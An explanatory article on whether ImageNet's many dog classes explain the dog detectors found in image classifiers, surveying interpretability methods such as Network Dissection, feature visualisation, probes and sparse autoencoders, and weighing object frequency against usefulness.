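# How class frequency in training data shapes the concepts learned by image classifiers

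## What is unequal in ImageNet, and why does it contain so many dogs?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "teapot" or "beagle". Engineers train it on photographs that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. During training, some parts of the program come to respond to recognisable things, such as wheels or the heads of dogs, although no one designed them to. Which parts form depends partly on the training photographs. The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In its most widely used version, almost 12% of the labels are kinds of dog, and classifiers trained on it contain many dog detectors. DeepDream, a 2015 program that alters a picture to make a chosen part of a classifier respond more strongly, became famous for pictures full of dogs.

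The network may have learned dog concepts because dogs are frequent in the data, but "frequent" has several meanings here, and in one of them dogs are no more frequent than umbrellas.

### From pixels to a label

The classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn grids of numbers into new grids. The first layer's input is the image, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small patches of weights. It slides each filter across the input and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the numbers they cover, adds up the products, and usually sets negative results to zero. The grid that one filter produces is called a channel. A *unit* here means one channel, or one neuron in a layer that has no grid, and its activation is how strongly it responds to a given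 image. A unit is a *detector* if it responds mainly to one nameable concept, according to a stated test. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so later units can respond to combinations of simpler features. For example, edges form textures and curves, which in turn form eyes or wheel rims.

At the top of the stack the network has reduced the image *x* to a list of numbers, *f(x)*. The last layer holds one list of weights, *w*, for each *class*, that is, for each label the network can output. Multiplying *f(x)* with a class's weights, entry by entry, and summing gives that class a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Training then lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, write for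 an image with correct class *y* among *K* classes as

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top w_{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(f(x)^\top w_{j})}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 6.9 when it is one in a thousand, which is the probability from guessing uniformly among a thousand classes. Training sums the loss over all the images and changes the weights in every layer in small steps toward a lower sum.

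The loss has one term per image, so a group of classes with more images contributes more terms. The loss does not depend on which classes resemble each other. Mistaking a miniature schnauzer for a standard schnauzer adds as much to it as mistaking the dog for a teapot, if the correct class received the same probability in both cases. The labels also affect the network only through its final output, and no term in the loss rewards a unit in the middle of the network for detecting anything in particular.

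### The thousand classes

ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets, called synsets, and arranges the synsets from general to specific. For example, "bird" falls under "vertebrate", which falls under "organism". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets. It also describes the yearly competition that began in 2010, for which the organisers picked 1,000 synsets as classes. No class may be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so "dog" and "beagle" cannot both be classes. The classes are usually called leaves, as in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), but some have narrower synsets beneath them in the full ImageNet that the competition does not use.

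The competition's list of 1,000 classes took three years to settle. In 2010 the organisers chose synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added a task that required drawing a box around the object, and replaced 321 classes. They dropped "New Zealand beach", for example, because it is hard to say where a beach ends in a photograph. They replaced 90 more classes in 2012, and the list has not changed since. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) write that it is not entirely clear why the competition ended up with these classes.

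The first meaning of "frequency" is the number of *images per class*, and by this measure the 2012 set, often called ImageNet-1k, is close to even. Its 1,281,167 training images are divided among 1,000 classes, which range from 732 to 1,300 images and average about 1,281. *Multi-path Convolutional Neural Networks for Complex Image Classification* (2015) notes that most classes have the maximum of 1,300.

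The evenness disappears when we sort the classes into *categories*, meaning broader groups such as "dog" or "vehicle". Xu and colleagues use a grouping of the thousand classes into 11 coarse ones, with 118 classes of dog and 59 of bird. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick reviewed the animal classes with ecologists and counted 398, including 93 of wild mammals, 35 of reptiles, 27 of insects and 8 of amphibians. Domestic dogs, a single species, have more classes than all the wild mammals together, while people have only three.

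The dogs' share of the images follows almost exactly from their share of the classes. Dogs make up 12.0% of the training set if every dog class has 1,300 images, and 10.5% in the worst case, where the whole shortfall of 18,833 images falls on the dog classes.

### 118, 120 or 126

Published counts of the dog classes differ, partly because they disagree on what counts as a dog. Hardt and Recht also count 118, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The remaining classes are those that WordNet places under its synset for the domestic dog. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) lists breeds such as the Chihuahua, the beagle and the komondor under that synset.

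Russakovsky and colleagues give the number of breeds as 120 in one passage and as more than 120 in another. Adding the three wild dogs in their appendix (the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog) to the 118 breeds gives 121, which doesn't quite explain the figure of 120. That figure more likely comes from a side competition held the same year on dog breeds alone, which had exactly 120 labels. Its list may not match the dogs among the thousand classes.

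*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which builds a test set from ImageNet's dogs, gives the highest figure, 126. It describes all 126 as breeds but does not list them. That is too many to all be breeds, because Luccioni and Rolnick count only 127 classes of domestic animals, and at least seven of those are not dogs (five cats, the cock and the hen). At most 120 classes can be domestic dogs, so at least six of the 126 must be wild animals. The total could consist of 118 breeds, three wild dogs, three wolves, the coyote and the hyena, which is not a dog, but this is a guess from arithmetic.

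The choice matters little, since the three counts are 11.8%, 12.0% and 12.6% of the classes, but 118 follows the clearest rule. The bird counts also differ slightly. Luccioni and Rolnick count 57 classes of wild birds, while Xu and colleagues count 59 classes of birds, and the cock and the hen would explain the difference.

### How the breeds came in

Most of the 118 dog classes were added in 2012, when all 90 of the competition's new classes were dog breeds. Unless some of the classes they replaced were also dogs, the 2011 competition had only 28 dog classes, about 3% of the total. Dogs' share of the classes therefore roughly quadrupled in a year, while the largest class stayed at 1,300 images.

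Russakovsky and colleagues say they included so many dog breeds to test fine-grained classification, the ability to tell apart things that look much alike. PASCAL VOC, the older competition on which they modelled theirs, had 20 classes, with a single class for all dogs. The essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* adds that earlier fine-grained datasets had used birds or styles of clothing. It offers no particular reason for the choice of dogs and says the organisers might as easily have chosen something else. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) asks whether a collection with so many breeds reflects human experience in general or only that of dog owners.

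*Fine-grained Categorization* (Göring, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) describes an entry in the 2012 side competition that gives some idea of what the breeds demand of a classifier. The team had 20,580 training images for 120 breeds, about 170 each. The task was difficult because two breeds of husky can look nearly the same, while two Great Danes can differ entirely in colour. The team chose the system's features by hand instead of using a neural network, and built a dog-head detector that looked for three dark circles in a triangle, the two eyes and the nose. They picked the head because dogs take up so many postures that no other part was as easy to find, and they credit the detector with a clear gain in accuracy. Their entry finished well behind those of two other teams, so it doesn't establish that the task requires a head detector. It does show that people trying to separate breeds, without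 considering how common dogs were, found dog heads worth detecting.

Networks trained on the thousand classes became good at distinguishing similar ones, such as breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues had a person practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, and compared the person's errors with those of GoogLeNet, a network from the 2014 competition. The person did slightly better overall, but fine-grained classes such as dogs, monkeys and snakes accounted for 37% of the person's errors and only 7% of the network's.

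The 2012 change therefore gave dogs a much larger share of the training images and made fine differences between dogs count towards the score. Either could plausibly lead a network to form dog features, and ImageNet-1k alone is not enough to separate their effects.

### Four things that "frequency" can mean

Class frequency can mean the number of images per class or the *number of classes in a category*, which is 118 for dogs and 1 for umbrellas. A related term is *label granularity*, which is how finely a fixed set of images is divided into classes. *Category share* is the fraction of all training images (or of all classes) that belong to a category.

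Suppose ImageNet had exactly 1,300 images in each of its thousand classes. Its 118 dog classes would together have 118 × 1,300 = 153,400 images, while its one umbrella class would have 1,300. The last two rows of the table change the dog classes and leave the other 882 unchanged.

| Arrangement | Classes in the category | Images per class | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, as one class | 1 | 1,300 | 0.1% |
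| Dogs, as 118 breeds | 118 | 1,300 | 11.8% |
| The same dog images under one label | 1 | 153,400 | 11.8% |
| Dogs, as 118 breeds with 11 images each | 118 | 11 | 0.1% |

Someone who finds more units for dogs than for umbrellas in an ImageNet network is comparing the first two rows. Images per class can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both. The number of classes and the share of images both differ by a factor of 118, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them explains the difference. Finding out would require training networks on datasets like those in the third and fourth rows.

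A real dataset resembles the third row. In 2013 the organisers added a task of finding every object in a scene, and for it they merged fine classes into 200 everyday ones, including "dog". Much of the training data came from the older set, so photographs of many breeds now shared one label. The fourth row is an extreme case of a long-tailed dataset, where a few classes have many images and most have few.

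None of these three quantities measures *object frequency*, how often a thing appears in the images whether or not anyone has labelled it. Each image in ImageNet-1k has a single label, so much of what it shows goes unrecorded. "Car wheel" is a class of its own, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* points out, but wheels also appear in images labelled "minivan", "sports car" and every other vehicle. Judged by labels, car wheels are as rare as umbrellas, but they must be far more common in the images. Only three classes are for people, yet Luccioni and Rolnick found humans in 6.7% of the validation images that are supposed to show wild animals. The breed labels also miss some dogs, since "dogsled" is a separate class and its photographs presumably show the dogs pulling the sled.

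The classes in ImageNet-1k are nearly equal in size because of how they were selected from the full collection, ImageNet-21k. Classes in the full collection have 650 images on average, but according to *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) the largest has 3,047 and many have just one. The full collection also splits some categories, such as vehicles, into very narrow classes while leaving other broad classes whole. It can include both a class and a broader class that contains it, so a photograph of a beagle could in principle be labeled "beagle" or "dog". If a network trained on ImageNet-21k has a surplus of some feature, one possible reason is that a class has more images, which can be ruled out for a network trained on ImageNet-1k.

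## How do researchers find out what concept a unit has learned?

To count the dog detectors in a network, researchers must first identify which units detect dogs. A unit outputs a grid of numbers, and training doesn't label the unit with a concept. Most methods therefore run a collection of test images, called a *probe set*, through the trained network and search for a concept associated with high activations. Older methods examine one unit at a time. Several newer ones search for concepts in combinations of units, because a network can represent a concept without having a separate unit for it.

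### Naming the top images by hand

The most direct method is to collect the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask people what the images have in common. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this for two networks of the same design, one trained to recognize the thousand classes of ImageNet and the other to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

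Their probe set held about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of scenes and half of objects. For each unit, they took the photographs with the highest activations. A photograph of a dog also shows grass, a collar and perhaps an owner, so they then had to find which part the unit responded to. They covered a square of 11 × 11 pixels, ran the altered photograph through the network, and recorded how much the activation changed. They repeated this test across the photograph, moving the square three pixels at a time, which produced about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. The results form a map in which the largest changes mark the region the unit responds to. They centred each map on the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps over the top photographs to get the unit's *receptive field*, the area of the image that affects it. In the last convolutional layer, the network's design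 allows a receptive field 195 pixels wide, but the measured ones were only about 70 pixels wide.

Zhou and colleagues used the receptive fields to crop each photograph to the part that had activated the unit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at 60 of these crops per unit. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the crops that did not fit it, and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. The share of crops that fit the theme is the unit's precision. The researchers kept only units with a precision above 75% (at least 46 of the 60 crops), and about 60% of the units in each layer passed.

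Because the workers choose their own words, this method can find a concept that is not on any predefined list. But it needs human work for every unit, and the workers judge only the top images. Suppose a unit responds to terriers but not to other dogs. All 60 cut-outs show terriers, the worker writes "dog", and the unit passes with a precision of 100% even though most dogs don't activate it.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, 2025) criticise studies that judge a unit's label only by the images that activate the unit most. They score a label by its correlation with the unit's activations across the whole probe set, so each dog image that leaves the unit inactive lowers the score of the label "dog". Having people check one label against every image would cost about $600. They therefore pay mainly for ratings of the images that affect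 the estimate most, correct the estimate for this uneven sampling, and combine the raters' answers statistically. They estimate that this lowered the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

### Network Dissection

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a calculation. Their probe set, Broden, combines several collections in which people had already outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. It also has labels for colours, textures and scenes, and covers 1,197 concepts in all. The procedure has four steps:

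1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over the whole probe set.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the outlines of each concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union. If *M* is the area that unit *k* marks in image *x*, and *L* is the area that concept *c* covers there, the score is

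$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 2,000 pixels, dogs cover 5,000 pixels, and the two areas overlap on 1,000. Together they cover 2,000 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the score is 1,000/6,000, or about 0.17. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and researchers give it only its highest-scoring label. This unit is a dog detector unless another concept scores higher. In practice, researchers count pixels across all the images that have labels of the relevant type, so a unit that outlines one dog well can still score low.

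The cut-off of 0.04 is low. In the example, an overlap of 270 pixels would meet it, with more than 85% of the marked area outside the dogs. One reason for a low cut-off is that a unit's strongest responses often cover only part of an object. Even if all 2,000 marked pixels were on dogs, the score would be 0.4. Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

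The 0.5% threshold affects which label a unit gets. Loosening it to include weaker responses made a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both match the colour brown better than anything else.

Network Dissection applies the same test to every unit without human judgement, which makes large networks comparable. However, it can only find concepts on its list. It has no label for a unit that responds to the corner of a room, and it can miss a unit whose concept is narrower than the label. For example, if one dog breed makes up 3% of the dog pixels in the probe set and has no label of its own, a unit that outlines that breed perfectly scores only 0.03 for "dog", so it does not count as a dog detector. An ImageNet network might well have units like this, because it has to separate 118 dog breeds.

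Later methods extended the list by combining its entries. Compositional Explanations, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe, searches for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", so a unit that responds to two unrelated things can get a label that covers both.

For each layer, Network Dissection mainly reports the number of *unique* detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit. Ten dog units therefore count as one unique detector. The same procedure also gives the number of units per concept, which we need to find out whether dogs have a surplus of units.

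### Making an image that activates the unit

Feature visualisation needs no probe set. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights, while feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The network's arithmetic makes it possible to calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the activation *a* of a chosen unit. Starting from random noise, a program changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times:

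$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here *η* is the step size. The resulting image shows what the unit responds to. DeepDream works the same way but targets a whole layer.

In its simplest form, the procedure produces noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applies the method to GoogLeNet, describes several remedies. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. A third uses a separate model of what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but it can be hard to tell whether a detail came from the classifier or from the model of photographs.

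Unlike top images, optimisation can separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, we can't tell from the photographs alone whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. An optimised image contains grass only if grass, or something like it, raises the activation.

But a single optimised image can mislead. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a GoogLeNet unit whose image showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Someone who relied on that image would have concluded that the unit detected dog heads. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset also indicated that the unit detected fur, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

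Feature visualisation produces a picture, so a person still has to name the concept. Sometimes no single name fits, as with another GoogLeNet unit that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*, and they are one reason to study combinations of units. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) applies feature visualisation to these combinations. It records the activations of a whole layer at one random position in each of a million ImageNet images, groups similar lists of activations, averages each group, and makes an image for each average. The resulting map has a region for people, even though ImageNet has hardly any classes for them. The map can only show combinations that occur in the sampled images.

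### Linear probes and concept vectors

A layer can represent a concept that no single unit detects. Suppose unit A has activation 1 for dogs and cars, unit B has activation 1 for dogs and cats, and each has activation 0 for everything else. Neither is a dog detector, since the top images of A include cars and those of B include cats. But the sum A + B is 2 for dogs and at most 1 for anything else, so a later layer can recognise every dog by adding the two activations.

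A *linear probe* searches for such sums. (It has nothing to do with the probe set except the name.) Its input is a set of images that people have sorted into those with the concept and those without it, together with the activations of a layer for each image. A simple classifier then learns one weight per unit. If **a** is the list of activations and **v** the list of weights, the probability that it gives to the concept is usually

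$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b)}}$$

where *b* is a constant that the classifier also learns. The outputs are the accuracy of the probe on new images and the list **v**, which is a *concept vector*, a direction in the space of all possible activations. In the example, equal positive weights on A and B and a suitable *b* would identify dogs perfectly.

Researchers can also use the weights to find which units contribute most to a prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name the action in a photograph, then multiplied each unit's activation by its weight. For a photograph of gardening, the units that contributed most included ones that Network Dissection had labelled "person", "arm" and "potted plant".

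A probe detects only the concept it was trained on, and training it requires labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the classifier uses it. Researchers often test for use by shifting the activations along the concept vector and recording whether the scores of the relevant classes change. A probe also does not show how many units contribute to a concept, because there is one probe for "dog" regardless of their number.

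Researchers still use probes as a standard for judging other methods. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of many concepts, such as the colours and patterns of birds, on two image models: CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels. They treat the probes' performance as an upper bound on what methods without labelled examples might recover.

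### Labels from image-text models

CLIP can also replace the human annotations that Network Dissection needs, because it can estimate how well any phrase fits any image. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP-Dissect, a method based on this ability. CLIP-Dissect takes a list of words and a probe set without annotations. CLIP scores every image for every word, which gives each word a pattern of scores across the probe set. The unit's activations on the same images form another pattern, and the method labels the unit with the word whose pattern is most similar.

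Testing thousands of words this way takes little compute, but the correct label still has to be on the list. If the list contains the names of ImageNet's classes, it has 118 labels for kinds of dog and one for umbrellas. A researcher would have to merge the breeds before comparing the two categories.

Other methods use a model to write a description of the unit. MILAN trains a small network to describe the images that activate a unit most. Describe-and-Dissect uses one model to caption cut-outs from the top images and a language model to summarise the captions. MAIA gives a language model tools to select, generate and edit images, so it can run its own tests on a unit.

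*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) combines description and testing in a loop. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the network processes the pictures. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better concept, usually for ten rounds. The loop begins with ten ImageNet class names, five that best match the unit and five chosen at random. In one case, an early label was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting in later rounds activated the unit more.

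*LINE* compares labelling methods on 100 units in each of several networks. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a generated picture of the concept LINE chose for a unit activated that unit more than a control image did 97% of the time. The figure was 87% for CLIP-Dissect and 85% for Describe-and-Dissect, and chance is 50%. The test somewhat favours LINE, which selects its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit. Describe-and-Dissect did better on the two networks trained on scenes when labels were scored by the correlation between a unit's activations and how well its label fits each image.

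Oikarinen and colleagues had people rate the labels that several methods gave to units in two vision models. Linear Explanations, which describe a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", did best overall. They beat recent methods based on language models, so a longer or more fluent description is not always better. The later LINE paper doesn't compare its method with Linear Explanations, so it is unclear which is better. Weighted sums also make it harder to count the units that detect a given concept, since it isn't obvious whether "3 × dog + 2 × cat" is a dog detector.

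### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts that units mix together, without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a layer, usually after the main network has finished training. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list of activations **a** into a list of new features **z**, which is usually longer. Its second half, the decoder, uses **z** to reconstruct the original activations:

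$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

In the simplest version, the function *σ* sets negative values to zero. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features, so that only a few of them are active for any image. Another version, TopK, limits the number of active features directly by keeping the *K* largest and setting the rest to zero. In the example with units A and B, an autoencoder could learn separate features for dogs, cars and cats, and reconstruct the activations of both units from them. Researchers then have to find out what each feature means, using the same methods as for units.

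Sparse autoencoders became a common method for studying vision models in 2025 and 2026. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the method to DINOv2, an image generator and a model that processes both images and text. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, on types of aircraft and then applied the method to it. Several features corresponded to recognisable aircraft structures, but others were still polysemantic, and the method located features only roughly in the image.

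Klotz and colleagues measured how well the features matched human-annotated concepts. They tested both single features and groups of up to three, because an autoencoder often splits a concept. "Striped belly", for instance, may become one feature for stripes and another for the belly. Groups matched the concepts better than single features in every type of autoencoder they tested, but on the bird images all types matched them much less well than the linear probes did. Much of what a probe could detect in the activations therefore did not appear as a feature or a small group of features.

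The researchers also made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute changed. For TopK autoencoders on birds, having more features improved the match with the annotations, but once the autoencoder was beyond a fairly small size, its features responded less reliably to the edits. A feature can therefore match a concept across a dataset because the two tend to occur together, without responding to the concept itself.

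Researchers have no agreed measure of how understandable the features are. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to guess a feature's concept from captions of image patches, and then to predict from that guess how active the feature would be on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, the model and the dataset. These scores did not correlate with an existing measure of how closely the images that activate a feature resemble each other. They agreed moderately with the scores of 16 people in a user study, but the study covered only two features.

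Counting dog features in an autoencoder is harder than counting dog units, because the researcher chooses the number of features. With more features, "dog" may split into fur, snouts and several breeds. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is also summed over its own training images. If these come from ImageNet, about 12% show dogs, so the autoencoder may use more features for dogs even if the classifier did not use more units for them. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to vary the autoencoder's training images separately from the classifier's.

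### What a count misses when units share a concept

Neither unit A nor unit B counts as a dog detector, although a probe recognises every dog. Zhou and colleagues tested how much the number of detectors depends on whether concepts line up with single units. They used a rotation to replace each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained network with a random mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. In a related test, they retrained the upper layers of a scene network and got an accuracy of 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

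The drop shows that the original units match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do, which is a reason to examine them. It also shows that the number of detectors can change greatly while the information in the layer stays the same. Ordinary design choices can also change this number with little change in accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy.

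Comparing dogs with umbrellas in the same layer of the same network avoids these differences in design. If the layer has more dog detectors than umbrella detectors, more of its units respond mainly to dogs, at least by the test in use. But the network may still hold a lot of information about umbrellas in units that also respond to other things. If rare categories are more likely than frequent ones to share units, counting detectors will exaggerate the difference in what the network has learned about them. Training a probe for each category on the same layer would help to check this, provided that both probes had the same number of examples and similarly difficult images to tell apart.

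## Which objects get detectors, and is it the frequent ones or the useful ones?

The best-known count of dog detectors comes from a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which online workers named what each unit detected in two networks. Both networks were AlexNets, which have 256 units in their last convolutional layer. One was trained on ImageNet-1k and the other on Places, which has 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Because the networks shared a design, differences between their detectors should come mainly from the training data and labels.

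These differences grow with depth. Zhou and colleagues found the 100 photographs in their probe set that most activated each layer. In an early layer, photographs of objects made up 55 of the top 100 for the ImageNet network and 47 for the Places network, close to their 48% share of the probe set. In the last layer before the output, the numbers were 78 and 24. Any effect of the training set on dog detectors should therefore appear mainly in the later layers. The counts below come from the last convolutional layer, where many units respond to whole objects.

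### Fifteen dog units out of 256

In the ImageNet network, 15 units detected dogs. Several more detected parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs, but Zhou and colleagues don't say how many.

Fifteen units are 5.9% of the layer, half of the dogs' 11.8% share of the classes. This does not show that dogs got less than their share, because the number of units that detect dog parts is unknown. Five part detectors would bring the dogs' share of the units to 7.8%, and 15 would bring it to 11.7%, almost exactly their share of the classes. Even with a full count, some units would be hard to assign, since a unit that responds to dogs' legs may also respond to the legs of cats and horses. Some of the 256 units respond to colours or textures that belong to no category, and excluding them would raise the dogs' share.

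The 118 dog classes have 15 whole-dog units between them, or about one for every eight classes, while the layer as a whole has 256 units for a thousand classes, or about one for every four. By this count, dogs have many units as a category but not many per breed. The layer has too few units for each class to have its own.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the objects with detectors tend to follow ImageNet's classes. This is a weaker claim than proportionality, and they did not test it with a correlation. They tested frequency against usefulness on the other network.

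### Frequent objects and informative objects

The labels in Places name scenes such as "bedroom", but 141 of the 256 units in the Places network detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp, and the people units responded to people of different sizes or doing different things. The other 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that the network also recognises scenes by their textures and parts.

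These totals depend somewhat on the procedure. In later work on Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues had new raters check the workers' descriptions of units in an AlexNet trained on the same 205 scene categories. The raters accepted descriptions for 194 of the 256 units, including 114 described as detecting objects and 21 as detecting whole scenes.

The Places network suits the comparison because none of its labels is "lamp". In ImageNet, each added dog breed brings both more dog images and another distinction the network has to make. In Places, a lamp can affect training only by appearing in the photographs and helping to predict the scene. The test therefore concerns object frequency, not images per class or the number of classes in a category.

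Places has no record of which objects its photographs show. Zhou and colleagues instead used the SUN database, which has 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene with the objects outlined, none of them also in Places. They matched the workers' descriptions to SUN's object names by hand, then compared two explanations:

1. **Frequency.** They counted how often each object appears in SUN and compared this with the number of units that detect it. The correlation was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.
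2. **Usefulness.** They measured how well each object, by itself, identifies each kind of scene. For every kind of scene they took the object that did best, and then counted how many kinds of scene each object came first for. The correlation between this count and the number of units was 0.84.

If these are Pearson correlations, which the paper does not specify, frequency accounts for 29% of the variation in the number of units and usefulness for 71%.

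A frequent object can be useless for classifying scenes if it appears equally often in all of them. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of bedroom and kitchen photographs. Every photograph shows a wall, while beds appear in 90% of the bedrooms and 2% of the kitchens. Walls are more than twice as frequent as beds, but a photograph with a wall still has only a 50% chance of being a bedroom. For a photograph with a bed, the chance is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.02), or about 98%.

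Another experiment in the same study found a similar pattern in the network's predictions. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the Places network classified correctly and removed outlined objects one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least. They stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. For bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the wall in only 28%, although nearly every bedroom photograph presumably shows a wall. For bookshops, a bookcase remained in 96%. The network's predictions therefore relied more on distinctive objects than on common ones, though the experiment didn't count how many units detect each object.

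### Does frequency matter once usefulness is known?

Frequency and usefulness are not independent. An object that never appears can't identify a scene, and an object that appears in many kinds of scene has more chances to be the best clue to one of them. The correlation of 0.54 might therefore exist only because frequent objects tend to be useful. A *partial correlation* can check this, since it estimates how two quantities are related after removing what a third explains linearly. If *u* is the number of units, *f* the frequency and *i* the usefulness, the partial correlation between units and frequency is

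$$r_{uf \cdot i} = \frac{r_{uf} - r_{ui}\, r_{fi}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ui}^2)(1 - r_{fi}^2)}}$$

Zhou and colleagues report $r_{uf} = 0.54$ and $r_{ui} = 0.84$, but not the correlation between frequency and usefulness, $r_{fi}$. The other two values allow it to be anywhere from about 0 to 0.91. The partial correlation for frequency changes greatly over this range:

| Correlation between frequency and usefulness | Frequency and units, given usefulness | Usefulness and units, given frequency |
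|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | −0.41 | 0.81 |

We can't tell from the published numbers whether frequency predicts anything beyond what usefulness does. The partial correlation between usefulness and the number of units, controlling for frequency, is at least 0.76 for every possible value of $r_{fi}$, so the overlap between the two predictors cannot explain that relationship.

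The result also calls for caution because it comes from one network, and SUN has only about 40 photographs per kind of scene. If objects are more or less common in SUN than in Places, the measured correlation with frequency could be lower than the true one. The measure of usefulness is also crude, since an object that is the second-best clue to fifty kinds of scene gets a score of zero. Most importantly, no one changed the frequency or usefulness of an object and trained the network again. An experiment could, for example, add lamps equally to every kind of scene, which would make them more frequent but not more informative.

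### The same question for parts of objects

A test on parts of objects also found a relationship with usefulness, but this one is easier to explain in other ways. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) studied an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to find the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC. They had outlines for 105 parts, such as horses' ears and car wheels, from 16 of these kinds.

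For each part, an automatic search looked for the group of units whose combined responses located it best. The score was average precision, which is high only if the units respond to most examples of the part and rarely respond elsewhere. Even with units combined, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30% in the last convolutional layer. To measure how useful a part is, the researchers blacked it out in the photographs and recorded how much the correct object's score fell.

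How well the units located a part had a correlation of 0.65 with the part's usefulness and 0.70 with its size. But size and usefulness also had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. The partial correlations calculated from these figures are about 0.12 for usefulness, controlling for size, and about 0.36 for size, controlling for usefulness.

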